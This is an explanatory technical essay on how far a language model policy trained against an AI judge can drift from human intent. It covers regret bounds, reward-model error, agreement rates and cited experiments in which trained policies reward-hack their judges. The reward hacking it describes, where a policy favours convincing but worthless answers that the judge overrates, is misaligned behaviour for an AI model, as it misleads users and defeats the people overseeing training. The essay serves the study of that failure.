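# How far a policy optimized against a model judge can fall short of human intent

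## What a guarantee relative to a judge promises

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model toward what people want from it. Developers use it when they cannot write the goal as a rule but people can still tell a better answer from a worse one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: training a language model that can follow users' questions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimizing the language model against the reward model's ratings. Lambert calls the reward signal in the last step "at best a proxy objective".

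Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and language models now do much of the labelling. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026) describes pipelines in which an AI evaluator replaces or supplements human annotators at low marginal cost. A model in this role is called a judge. There are theorems showing that a given training method finds a policy close to the best one, as measured by the reward behind the labels. If a judge produced the labels, that reward is the judge's, and the theorem doesn't establish how well the policy does what people want.

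### Policies, rewards and values

A language model takes text from a user, called the prompt, and returns text, called the response. It assigns a probability to every possible response and samples from that distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. This distribution is called a policy, written π, and π(y | x) is the probability of response y to prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before optimization, typically after it has already learned from example answers. Developers also validate the judge on the reference policy's outputs.

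The judge's score for a response is r_J(x, y). The human reward, r_H(x, y), represents human intent, meaning how well the response serves what people want. The judge error, e = r_J − r_H, is positive where the judge overrates a response.

A rater's verdict is only an estimate of human intent, r_H. Raters have limited time and knowledge, and a persuasive response can mislead them just as it can mislead a model judge.

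A policy's value is its reward averaged over prompts and over its responses. This value is V_J(π) under the judge's score and V_H(π) under the human reward. The judge-optimal policy has the highest V_J among the allowed policies. Regret is the value of the best comparator policy minus the value of the policy obtained, so it also depends on which reward is used.

### How a judge enters training

In the simplest arrangement, the judge's output is the reward. *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives a formula for a common version. The judge receives the prompt, the response and one rubric criterion, and outputs True or False. The reward is a fixed weight w if the output is True and zero otherwise. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-reward responses more probable. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI,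 checks the criteria during training. In one baseline, it judges preferences directly, without a rubric.

Some of these algorithms use only differences in score. GRPO, the method in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), samples a group of responses to each query and trains on their relative rewards, so the policy learns nothing from a group whose responses all get the same score from the judge. That paper also uses GPT-OSS-120B, this time as the external grader of the trained policies.

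A judge can also label data. It compares two responses to a prompt and names the better one, and developers fit a reward model to many such comparisons. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a latent reward r fixes the probability that the annotator prefers response a to response b:

P(a preferred to b | x) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))]

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it rests on the same assumption. The reward r reflects the preferences of whoever compared the responses. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, attribute the labels to "some human or AI annotator" and use one formalism for both, which is reasonable for a proof about optimization because the algebra is the same. Xia and colleagues need the distinction, so they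 use separate symbols for the probability that a human prefers the first response and the probability that the AI evaluator does. They define bias as any difference between the two, and their list of known examples includes preferences for longer answers, for answers from models similar to the judge, and for whichever answer comes first.

### The form of the guarantee

A typical theorem has a short conclusion. Write π̂ for the trained policy and π_best for the judge-optimal one. Then, with high probability,

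V_J(π_best) − V_J(π̂) ≤ ε

where ε is a small number that shrinks as the data grow. In words, no allowed policy would score much better with the judge than the trained one does. The human reward r_H does not occur in the inequality, and it does not occur in the usual assumptions either.

Papers rarely write the subscript J that marks a reward as the judge's. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) states its goal for an unknown reward r* that generated the labels, and calls the corresponding value the true expected reward. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) targets the optimal policy under the "true reward function", and gives a human annotator as its example of the oracle that ranks answers. The proofs hold unchanged if a judge does the ranking, but r* is then r_J, and "true" no longer refers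 to human preferences.

Huang and colleagues do address one kind of reward error, which comes from fitting a reward model to a finite set of comparisons. The fitted model differs from the reward that generated the comparisons, and a policy optimized against it can exploit the difference. Their theorem bounds the resulting loss relative to a fixed comparator policy. The bound falls as the inverse square root of the number of labelled pairs and also depends on how well the data cover the comparator. More labels from the same judge therefore bring the policy closer to the judge's optimum but do not reduce the difference between r_J and r_H.

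Other theorems add up the shortfall over many rounds of learning and call the total regret. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) summarizes earlier results in which regret after T rounds grows only like log T, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. The objective in those results also penalizes departure from the reference policy. Here too, regret is measured against whichever reward supplied the feedback.

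Another group of theorems does not use scores. Preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no single score per response can represent that. Rosset and colleagues therefore start from a preference function, which gives the probability that one response beats another. Their target is a Nash equilibrium, here a policy whose responses win at least half of their comparisons against any rival policy. They prove that their idealized algorithm converges to this equilibrium on average. Their practical version uses GPT-4 as the preference oracle, so the equilibrium is then defined by GPT-4's preferences. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the distance from equilibrium relative to an oracle P*. In its experiments, a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, supplies the preferences during training, and GPT models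 are the graders in the headline evaluations.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization and point out that it does not inherit the convergence guarantees, because it works with finite samples, filtered pairs and a single selected checkpoint. The guarantees also require assumptions that may not hold for a neural network, such as that the class of policies contains each update the theory calls for. In their main runs, GPT-4o rated the responses, wrote the model answers and judged the outcome. Three iterations raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3% on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark. The gain is substantial as judged by GPT-4o, but the benchmark figure does not show how much of it people would endorse.

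The gap between theory and practice is a separate problem from the judge's disagreement with people. To isolate the disagreement, we can assume the theorem holds fully in practice, even with ε equal to zero.

### Two ways of optimizing against a judge

Best-of-n does not change the model's weights. The system draws n responses from π_ref, the judge scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimization. At n = 1 the resulting policy is π_ref, and as n grows, rare responses with high scores are more likely to be drawn.

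Training usually takes the form of a trade-off. The developer maximizes judge value minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

V_J(π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The density ratio π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) is how many times more likely a response is under the optimized policy than under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of that ratio over the optimized policy's outputs, measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The penalty is the KL divergence multiplied by a coefficient β > 0.

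If the class of policies is rich enough, this objective has an exact solution, the KL-regularized optimum:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_J(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A large β keeps the policy near π_ref. As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the responses that the judge scores highest.

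Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as before, because the response must appear among the n draws to be chosen. Under the KL-regularized optimum, with scores between 0 and 1, this density ratio can approach exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1.

### The three-response example

Suppose a model has only three possible responses to a prompt. One is poor and one is good, and the judge's scores for both match human intent exactly. The third is flawed but convincing, such as a fluent answer based on a source that does not exist. It is worthless to the user, but the judge gives it the highest possible score.

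| Response | Probability under π_ref | Human reward r_H | Judge score r_J | Judge error e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.499 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Good | 0.500 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Flawed but convincing | 0.001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The reference policy has a human value of 0.499 × 0.2 + 0.500 × 0.8 + 0.001 × 0 = 0.4998. Its judge value is 0.5008, so the judge is off by only 0.001 on the model it has seen.

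With no penalty or other restriction, the judge-optimal policy always gives the flawed response. Its judge value is 1 and its human value is 0. The density ratio of the flawed response is 1 / 0.001 = 1,000, and the KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9 nats. The policy has zero regret under the judge's score, so it satisfies the guarantee.

An imperfect optimizer offers little protection. Suppose a theorem gives ε = 0.01, so the trained policy has a judge value of at least 0.99. The best such policy for the user gives the good response whenever it doesn't give the flawed one, but it must still give the flawed one at least 95% of the time, so its human value is at most 0.04. In this example, a theorem with a smaller ε makes the outcome worse for people, because the policy must give the flawed response even more often.

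The result is the same when the judge labels pairs of responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a judge with these scores prefers the flawed response to the good one in about 55% of comparisons, whereas people with the human rewards in the table would prefer it in about 31%. A reward model fitted to enough of the judge's labels recovers the judge's ranking, with the flawed response at the top.

Milder optimization does better for a while.

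| Policy | Probability of the flawed response | Judge value | Human value |
|---|---|---|---|
| π_ref | 0.0010 | 0.5008 | 0.4998 |
| Best-of-n, n = 9 | 0.0090 | 0.8006 | 0.7917 |
| Best-of-n, n = 1,000 | 0.6323 | 0.9265 | 0.2942 |
| KL-regularized, β = 0.1 | 0.0145 | 0.8014 | 0.7869 |
| KL-regularized, β = 0.02 | 0.9778 | 0.9956 | 0.0178 |
| Judge-optimal | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With nine draws, the system nearly always draws the good response and seldom the flawed one, which brings the human value close to its maximum of 0.8. Beyond n = 9 the human value falls, and from n = 471 on it is lower than the unoptimized model's. The judge value keeps rising throughout, so someone watching only the judge's scores would not see the decline. Huang and colleagues call this pattern overoptimization, in which true quality can degrade while performance under the reward model continues to improve.

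The example is deliberately extreme and doesn't show whether, or how often, real judges make such errors. It does show that the guarantee alone doesn't imply any human value above the worst possible one. A better bound requires information about the judge. The usual evidence is agreement with human annotators, as in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), where a judge scored 0.786 on Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, against 0.807 for the human raters. But optimization changes which responses the model produces, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) warns that a policy can move into regions where its reward model is less reliable. In the three-response example, the human loss relative to the reference policy is 0.4998, and all of it comes from a response that π_ref gives once in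 a thousand times.

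## Adding the judge's error to the guarantee: the triangle inequality

Adding the judge's error to the theorem's ε can turn a theorem about the judge into a claim about people. If the trained policy is nearly as good as the judge's optimum, and the judge is nearly right about what people want, the policy should be close to what people want. This follows the triangle inequality, by which the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The reasoning is valid if the judge's error is taken over the right outputs, and an exact identity shows which outputs those are.

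### The three-term identity

Write π* for the comparator, here the allowed policy with the highest human value. The human regret of the trained policy π̂ is V_H(π*) − V_H(π̂). Adding and subtracting each policy's judge value gives

V_H(π*) − V_H(π̂) = [V_H(π*) − V_J(π*)] + [V_J(π*) − V_J(π̂)] + [V_J(π̂) − V_H(π̂)]

The middle bracket is the judge regret against π*. It is at most the theorem's ε, because no allowed policy has a higher judge value than the judge-optimal one. The other two brackets are averages of the judge error e, so

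human regret ≤ ε + E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e]

where E_π̂[e] is the average error over the trained policy's outputs and E_π*[e] the average over the comparator's. The signs matter. People lose when the judge overrates what the trained policy produces or underrates what the comparator would have produced, and errors in the opposite directions help them. The reference policy, on whose outputs developers validated the judge, does not appear at all.

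In the three-response example, the comparator always gives the good response, which has a value of 0.8 under both rewards. For the judge-optimal policy, the identity gives 0 + (0.8 − 1) + 1 = 0.8. Judge regret is negative because the judge scores the trained policy higher than the comparator. The whole loss comes from the judge overrating the trained policy's outputs.

Reinforcement learning theory uses the same identity when an algorithm estimates rewards from data. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the shortfall of a trained policy into an optimization error, the estimation error under the best policy and the estimation error under the trained policy. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) still begins its regret analysis with this split. Jin and colleagues explain that the error under the trained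 policy is the hardest to control because the algorithm chose the policy using the estimates that contain the errors. They illustrate this with a choice among actions that are all worth zero. Each estimate is unbiased, but the algorithm picks the action with the highest estimate, which is usually too high. With 100 actions, one observation of each and noise of standard deviation 1, the estimate for the chosen action is about 2.5 too high on average.

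Jin and colleagues train against a deliberately low estimate. To apply their method to a judge, we need a number Γ(x, y) for each response that is at least as large as the judge's error on that response, whether the judge rates it too high or too low. The lowered score r_J − Γ is then never above r_H, so a policy that maximizes it gains nothing from overrating. The policy's human regret is at most twice the average of Γ over the comparator's outputs. In the three-response example, Γ could be 0 for the poor and good responses and 1 for the flawed one, and the policy would choose the good response. Jin and colleagues can compute Γ because their errors come from limited data and shrink as the data grow. A judge's bias toward convincing but flawed answers does not shrink with more scores from the same judge, so someone would already have to know that the flawed response was suspect to set its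 Γ to 1.

### Bounds from the largest error

Suppose the judge is never wrong by more than δ, on any prompt or response. Then E_π̂[e] is at most δ and E_π*[e] is at least −δ, which gives the worst-case bound

human regret ≤ ε + 2δ

The factor of 2 allows for a judge that overrates one policy and underrates the other. In the three-response example δ is 1, so the bound is 2, although human regret cannot exceed 0.8.

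The spread of the error, its largest value minus its smallest, gives a sharper result. Write it s:

human regret ≤ ε + s

The spread s is at most 2δ and can be far less. A judge that adds 0.3 to every score has δ = 0.3 and s = 0, and it ranks all policies as people would. The constant raises E_π̂[e] and E_π*[e] equally, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

Offsets that vary by prompt cancel too. Suppose a judge overrates every answer to a medical question by 0.4 and scores everything else correctly. The spread of its error across all prompts is 0.4, but both policies answer the same medical questions and receive the same bonus for them. The bound therefore needs only the spread among responses to a single prompt, averaged over prompts. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* uses the same cancellation in its proof, where the error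 of the estimated reward appears as the difference between its averages under the new and previous policies.

In the three-response example, the spread bound is 1 and the actual regret is 0.8. Without further information, no smaller multiple of s is guaranteed to hold. For example, if two responses have human rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 and the judge scores both at 0.5, the errors are −0.2 and 0.2, so s = 0.4. A policy that always gives the worse response then has no judge regret and a human regret of exactly 0.4, equal to s.

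The spread s is taken over every response an allowed policy might give, so human ratings of a sample can prove a lower bound on s but not an upper bound. If the sample happens to contain only poor and good responses from the example, the observed spread is zero.

### A reward model between the judge and the policy

When developers fit a reward model to the judge's labels, the policy is one step further from people. Let r_M be the reward model's score. Its error splits exactly:

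r_M − r_H = (r_M − r_J) + (r_J − r_H)

Both parts of the error can go into the earlier bounds. The spread of the total error is at most the sum of the two parts' spreads, and its average on the trained policy's outputs is the sum of the two parts' averages on those outputs.

Developers usually measure the two errors on different data. They test the reward model on held-out comparisons labelled by the judge, and they test the judge on human-rated outputs of the reference policy. Suppose the reward model in the three-response example copies the judge perfectly, even on the trained policy's outputs. Its error relative to the judge is 0, and the judge's average error on the reference policy is 0.001. The sum is 0.001, but the reward model's actual error on the trained policy's outputs is 1. The sum doesn't bound this error because no one measured the judge's error on the trained policy's outputs.

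### Disagreement rates and win rates

For judges that choose between two responses, the disagreement rate serves as the distance. If the judge and the users give different verdicts on a pair, a panel of experts must disagree with at least one of them. On any fixed distribution of pairs, the judge's disagreement rate with users is therefore at most its disagreement rate with experts plus the experts' disagreement rate with users. For example, if the judge agrees with experts on 90% of pairs and experts agree with users on 85%, the judge agrees with users on at least 75%.

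With two possible verdicts, the actual figure lies between 75% and 95%. It is 75% if the judge and the users never disagree with the experts on the same pair, and 95% if the users disagree with the experts on every pair where the judge does. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, it is 78%.

An agreement rate of 90% is a realistic starting point. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared LLM judges with labels aggregated from five experts and found exact agreement of 89% on whether an answer showed memorization, 92% on its validity and 66.7% on a five-level score for structure. If another group agreed with the experts on 85% of the same items, it would be guaranteed to agree with the judges on at least 74%, 77% and about 52% of them, respectively. Exact agreement is a strict measure for a graded score. The structure judge was within one level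 of the experts on 98.5% of 135 examples, and its average distance from them was a little over a third of a level. Average absolute distances also obey the triangle inequality, so they can be combined in the same way, and they lose less information than exact agreement does.

Every link in the chain must be measured on the same items. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that exploit shortcuts in machine learning tasks, used two LLMs to judge whether a run involved cheating. The two judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, and each matched the human label on 19 of 25 cases (76%). These two rates can't be chained because the human-labeled cases were mostly difficult ones, especially ones on which the judges had disagreed. *BAITBENCH* describes the human comparison as an audit of disagreements rather than an unbiased estimate of accuracy.

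The links also have to use the same kind of human reference. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), the correlation between judges and people on task quality rises from 0.418 to 0.519 when the target is the mean of three raters instead of a single rater, because averaging removes noise. A chain that mixes the two targets would mistake this noise reduction for an improvement in the judge. Using one LLM to validate another also calls for caution, because judges may share errors and so agree with each other much more than with people. In the same paper, on 2,430 pairs of answers about community health, agreement corrected for chance was 0.445 between LLM judges but only 0.128 between LLM judges and people.

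Disagreement rates also limit the error in a judge's win rate, which is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the policy's response to an opponent's. Each disputed pair changes the number of wins by at most one, so the human win rate differs from the judge's by at most their disagreement rate on the same pairs. With 25% disagreement, if the judge's win rate is 60%, the human win rate could be anywhere from 35% to 85%. The judge's 60% would establish that people prefer the policy only if disagreement were below 10%, or if there were evidence that the judge's disagreements with people don't favour the policy.

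Theorems about reaching a Nash equilibrium, such as the one for Direct Nash Optimization, have the same limit. People prefer the judge's equilibrium policy to any rival at a rate of at least 50% minus the rate at which the judge and people disagree on those pairs. In the three-response example, the judge-optimal policy is the equilibrium for a judge that always picks the higher-scoring response. When that policy is compared with one that always gives the good response, the judge always prefers it and people never do, so the disagreement rate on those pairs is 100%.

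### The same argument in learning theory

Learning theorists worked out this kind of composition well before language models served as judges. Crammer, Kearns and Wortman (2008), in *Learning from Multiple Sources*, considered a learner that wants to predict one person's labels but has more data from other people with similar tastes. They assume a known limit on how much each source disagrees with the target. For yes-or-no labels their theorem has the form

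error ≤ best possible error + 2 × average disagreement of the sources + sampling error

The average weights each source by its number of labels. With 1,000 human labels and 9,000 labels from a judge that disagrees with people on 10% of items, the disagreement term is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. More judge labels reduce the sampling error but raise the disagreement term toward 0.20. The factor of 2 appears for the same reason as in the worst-case bound, because the judge's labels can understate the learned classifier's error and overstate the best classifier's.

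The exact form of the bound depends on how one measures error. Squared error violates the ordinary triangle inequality. For the points 0, 1 and 2, the squared distance between neighbours is 1, but the squared distance between the ends is 4, which is more than 1 + 1. Crammer and colleagues show that the inequality holds for squared error if the sum is multiplied by 2, and in their general theorem this raises the multiplier on the disagreement term from 2 to 6. When someone validates a judge by mean squared error, each comparison in the chain therefore adds more to the bound.

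Their sources may label differently, but they all label inputs from one distribution. For a judge the input is a prompt together with a response, and optimization changes which responses occur. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, allow the inputs to change as well. Their first theorem says that a classifier's error on new inputs is at most the sum of

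- its error on the old inputs,
- the distance between the two input distributions, defined as twice the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of inputs,
- the difference between the correct labels in the two settings.

In the three-response example, suppose the judge and people each accept any response that scores at least 0.5. They disagree only on the flawed response. People's standards stay the same, so the labelling difference is zero.

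| Policy | Judge's error rate on π_ref | Distance from π_ref | Bound on the judge's error rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, n = 9 | 0.001 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.009 |
| Judge-optimal | 0.001 | 1.998 | 1.999 | 1 |

The bound is uninformative for the judge-optimal policy, because it is at least 1 and no error rate can exceed 1. It is nearly as uninformative for best-of-n, even though the judge is almost always right. Most of the distance comes from the shift from poor responses to good ones, where the judge makes no mistakes, but this shift raises the bound as much as any other shift of the same size.

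Ben-David and colleagues regard this distance as too strict and hard to estimate, and their second theorem replaces it. Fix a class of possible classifiers, here possible judges. The new distance counts only changes in how often two members of the class disagree, and it requires no labels. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the bound is

error on new inputs ≤ error on old inputs + ½ × new distance + λ

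where λ, the joint error, is the lowest total of old and new error that any single classifier in the class achieves. The proof passes through that best classifier. It applies the triangle inequality on the new inputs to get from the labels to the best classifier and from there to the judge, and then uses it again on the old inputs to return to the labels.

The three-response example shows how much the bound depends on λ. If the class contains only the judge itself, no two members disagree, so the distance is zero. But λ is then 0.001 + 1 = 1.001, which already includes the judge's error on the trained policy's outputs, the quantity the bound is meant to limit. If the class also contains a perfect judge that rejects the flawed response, λ is zero, half the distance is 0.999, and the bound is exactly 1, the true error rate. Unlabelled outputs are enough to find the distance but not λ. Finding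 λ requires human labels on the trained policy's outputs, and those labels are enough to measure the judge's error there directly.

### Distances between reward functions

Many developers validate a judge by correlation instead of agreement. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) had three legal experts rate model outputs on 200 sampled cases, then used the judge whose scores correlated best with the experts' to provide training rewards. Correlations can't be combined by simply adding their shortfalls from 1. If a judge correlates at 0.9 with experts and experts at 0.9 with users, the judge's correlation with users can be as low as 0.62.

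Converting a correlation ρ to the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), restores the triangle inequality. This distance runs from 0 for perfect correlation to 1 for perfect opposition. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) uses it to define EPIC, a distance between reward functions for an agent that moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step. EPIC first standardizes the rewards to remove potential shaping, which is any adjustment that changes an agent's total reward only by an amount fixed by its starting state. Like a per-prompt offset, such an adjustment never changes which policy is best. EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the standardized rewards over a chosen coverage distribution of steps.

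Gleave and colleagues recommend the triangle inequality for almost exactly the situation of a model judge. When the true reward is expensive to query, one can fit a proxy to it once, establish that the proxy lies within some small distance of the truth, and compare all later reward models with the proxy. They also prove a regret bound. For a policy that is optimal under one reward R_B, the regret under another reward R_A is at most

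16 · K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R_A‖₂ measures the size of the reward R_A, and γ is the discount on future rewards. K says how well the coverage distribution covers the two optimal policies: neither may take any step more than K times as often as it occurs in the coverage distribution. One of those two policies is the one optimized for the judge.

If the three-response example is treated as a single step with no future, and π_ref is the coverage distribution, the judge's scores and the human rewards have a correlation of 0.994 and an EPIC distance of only 0.05. But K is 1,000, and the regret bound is several hundred. Under a uniform coverage distribution (probability one third for each response), the correlation falls to 0.04 and the distance rises to 0.69. So EPIC can be used to detect the bad judge if whoever chooses the distribution gives the flawed response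 enough weight. A uniform distribution is impractical for real text, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) proposes DARD, a variant of EPIC that uses knowledge of how the environment behaves to avoid scoring learned rewards on situations far from their training data. This makes the comparison more realistic, but Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that DARD has no regret bound. They also criticize EPIC's bound, because the size of a reward can be large even when the best and worst policies differ very little. Their family of distances, STARC, bounds regret as a share of that difference. The bound covers any change of policy that the judge's reward favours, whether or not the new policy is optimal. A small STARC distance is also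 necessary for low regret, because if the distance is large, some change of policy that one reward favours must cause a corresponding loss under the other.

For the three-response example, one simple STARC distance subtracts each reward's unweighted average, scales the results to length one and measures the gap between them. It gives 1.39 on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies identically, to 2, for opposite rankings. This is a clear warning because the distance gives the flawed response the same weight as the other two. Calculating it therefore also requires the human reward for the flawed response.

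In experiments with small random environments, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. The correlation between distance and actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimating the distance from samples was harder. In a simulated robot arm, two rewards with a true distance of zero had an estimated distance of about 0.9, compared with 1.7 for exact opposites. The estimates still put the rewards in the expected order, but a regret bound depends on the size of the distance. The theory also assumes finitely many states and actions.

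The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such distances as particularly suitable when a dataset contains ground-truth rewards. For a language model, the dataset would need human ratings of the responses the optimized policy will favour, but that policy doesn't yet exist when developers validate the judge. Adding the judge's error to the guarantee is valid, but the whole difficulty is then estimating E_π̂[e], the judge's average error over outputs that no one has rated.

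## Why a high average agreement rate does not bound the error after optimization

Developers usually have an agreement rate instead of E_π̂[e]. This rate, which papers on reward models call accuracy, is the share of validation items or pairs on which the judge and human raters give the same verdict. It is an average over the responses in the validation set, and optimization replaces those responses with the ones the judge scores highest. So 95% agreement on the validation set does not imply that the judge will be wrong about 5% of the time after training.

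### A counterexample for every rate below 100%

Suppose the judge and people each accept or reject a response, and they disagree on a share η of the reference policy's outputs. For any η above zero, however small, all the disagreement can fall on the responses with the highest judge scores.

For each prompt, take a set B of responses that the reference policy π_ref produces with total probability η. Such sets exist because a language model spreads tiny probabilities over a very large number of responses. Outside B, let the judge's score equal the human reward and stay below 1. Inside B, let the human reward be 0 and the judge's score be 1. The judge then agrees with people on a fraction 1 − η of the reference policy's outputs, and its average error over all of those outputs is only η. But the judge-optimal policy produces only responses from B. The judge is wrong about every one of them,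 and the policy's human value is 0, the lowest possible.

This works for every η above zero, so no formula that uses only the agreement rate can guarantee a human value above the minimum. If the judge agreed with people on exactly 100% of pairs, it would rank all responses as they do, because a language model gives every response some probability. But no finite sample can establish complete agreement. Even if judge and raters agree on all 3,000 outputs in a sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate is about 0.1%.

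Comparing responses in pairs doesn't help. When both responses come from π_ref, the judge and people disagree only if exactly one of the two is in B, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η). B can therefore have a probability of 0.5% when the judge agrees with people on 99% of pairs, and 5.3% when it agrees on 90%.

In the three-response example, B contains only the flawed response. About half of all pairs drawn from π_ref have different human rewards, and only 0.4% of those include the flawed response. The judge and people therefore agree on about 99.6% of these pairs. A developer who collected 250 such pairs would have a 37% chance of finding no disagreement.

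Real judges fall far short of 99.6% agreement. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues compared judges with votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. On hard prompts, the best judge, an ensemble of several models, matched 68.6% of the votes. Some of the disagreement is noise in single votes, but we can't tell from the votes how much of the rest is concentrated on high-scoring responses.

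### How selection finds the rare errors

Optimization doesn't have to go all the way to the judge-optimal policy to do damage. Best-of-n returns the flawed response whenever at least one of the n draws is flawed, which has probability 1 − 0.999^n. It returns the poor response only if all n draws are poor, and otherwise it returns the good one. The human value is therefore

V_H(best-of-n) = 0.8 × 0.999^n − 0.6 × 0.499^n

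The second term is the loss from drawing only poor responses. It halves with each extra draw and is almost zero by n = 9, which explains the peak of about 0.792 there. After that, the slow decline of the first term lowers the human value to 0.724 at n = 100 and 0.294 at n = 1,000. With 693 draws, the system is more likely than not to return the flawed response.

The judge and its agreement rate on the reference policy's pairs stay the same throughout, but at n = 1,000 the judge misjudges 63% of the outputs that users receive. With a less accurate judge, the decline can start at a much smaller n. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of pairs and all its errors are on the responses it scores highest, best-of-16 returns one of those misjudged responses 58% of the time.

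Training usually involves scoring many more responses than best-of-n does. For example, a run of 1,200 steps with 1,024 responses per step scores about 1.2 million. An error that the starting model makes once in 100,000 outputs would appear about a dozen times even if the policy did not change, and each high score for such an error makes that kind of response more likely at the next step.

### The size of errors and the source of the pairs

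An agreement rate also counts every error equally. Suppose people rated the poor, good and flawed responses at 0.79, 0.80 and 0.78, and the judge still put the flawed one first and ordered the other two correctly. The judge-optimal policy would lose only 0.02 of human value instead of 0.8, but agreement would be the same 99.6%, so the rate alone can't be used to tell how large the loss is.

In the example, the validation pairs come from the policy that the developer is about to optimize, but such pairs often come from other models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five reward models trained on different mixtures of outputs from the policy's starting point and outputs from other models. The reward model trained only on other models' outputs was right on 76.2% of pairs from other models but 58.7% of pairs from the policy. The one trained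 only on the policy's own outputs was right on 63.0% and 66.0%, respectively. A benchmark built from other models' responses would thus have ranked the first reward model higher, even though the second was more accurate on the policy's outputs. In the experiments, reward models with high accuracy on other models' outputs and low accuracy on the policy's own were less effective for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking (overoptimization).

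Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to sample the validation pairs from the policy's starting model. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels, and treated each in turn as the true reward for the others. They then measured how well accuracy predicted the regret of the optimized policies. Using pairs from the policy's starting model raised the rank correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65 under proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 under best-of-n.

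The quality of the responses in the pairs mattered more. For PPO, accuracy predicted regret best when the better response in each pair ranked near the top by true reward. This fits the counterexample, because a strongly optimized policy depends on how the judge rates responses that are rare in an ordinary sample from any model.

### Judges with similar agreement and opposite results

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, directly tested whether a judge's agreement rate predicts what happens when a policy is trained against it. GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers call the gold-standard judge, took the place of people. They used its scores, from 0 to 9, both to train smaller judges and to evaluate the policies trained against those judges.

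The smaller judges were Qwen3 models, an open-weight family from Alibaba, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly, while reasoning judges wrote out their thinking first. Most reasoning judges learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning (distillation), then used reinforcement learning to get closer to its scores. Liu and colleagues trained two reasoning judges without distillation for comparison. All the judges learned from responses by a pool of other models, and the researchers measured their agreement with the gold judge on 738 held-out examples from the same source.

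The instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B were then trained against the judges with GRPO. The gold judge scored the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts. The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's α times 100.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Policies according to the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
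| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 4B, reasoning, with distillation | 85.9 | High scores |
| 8B, reasoning, with distillation | 89.3 | High scores |

Policies trained against the judge with the highest agreement in the table failed, while policies trained against a judge with one of the lowest did well. The 8B judge without distillation and the 4B judge with it differ by 0.05 points of agreement, but their policies had opposite results. In nearly every case, the policies scored close to the maximum with the judge they trained against, so the training scores did not reveal the failures either.

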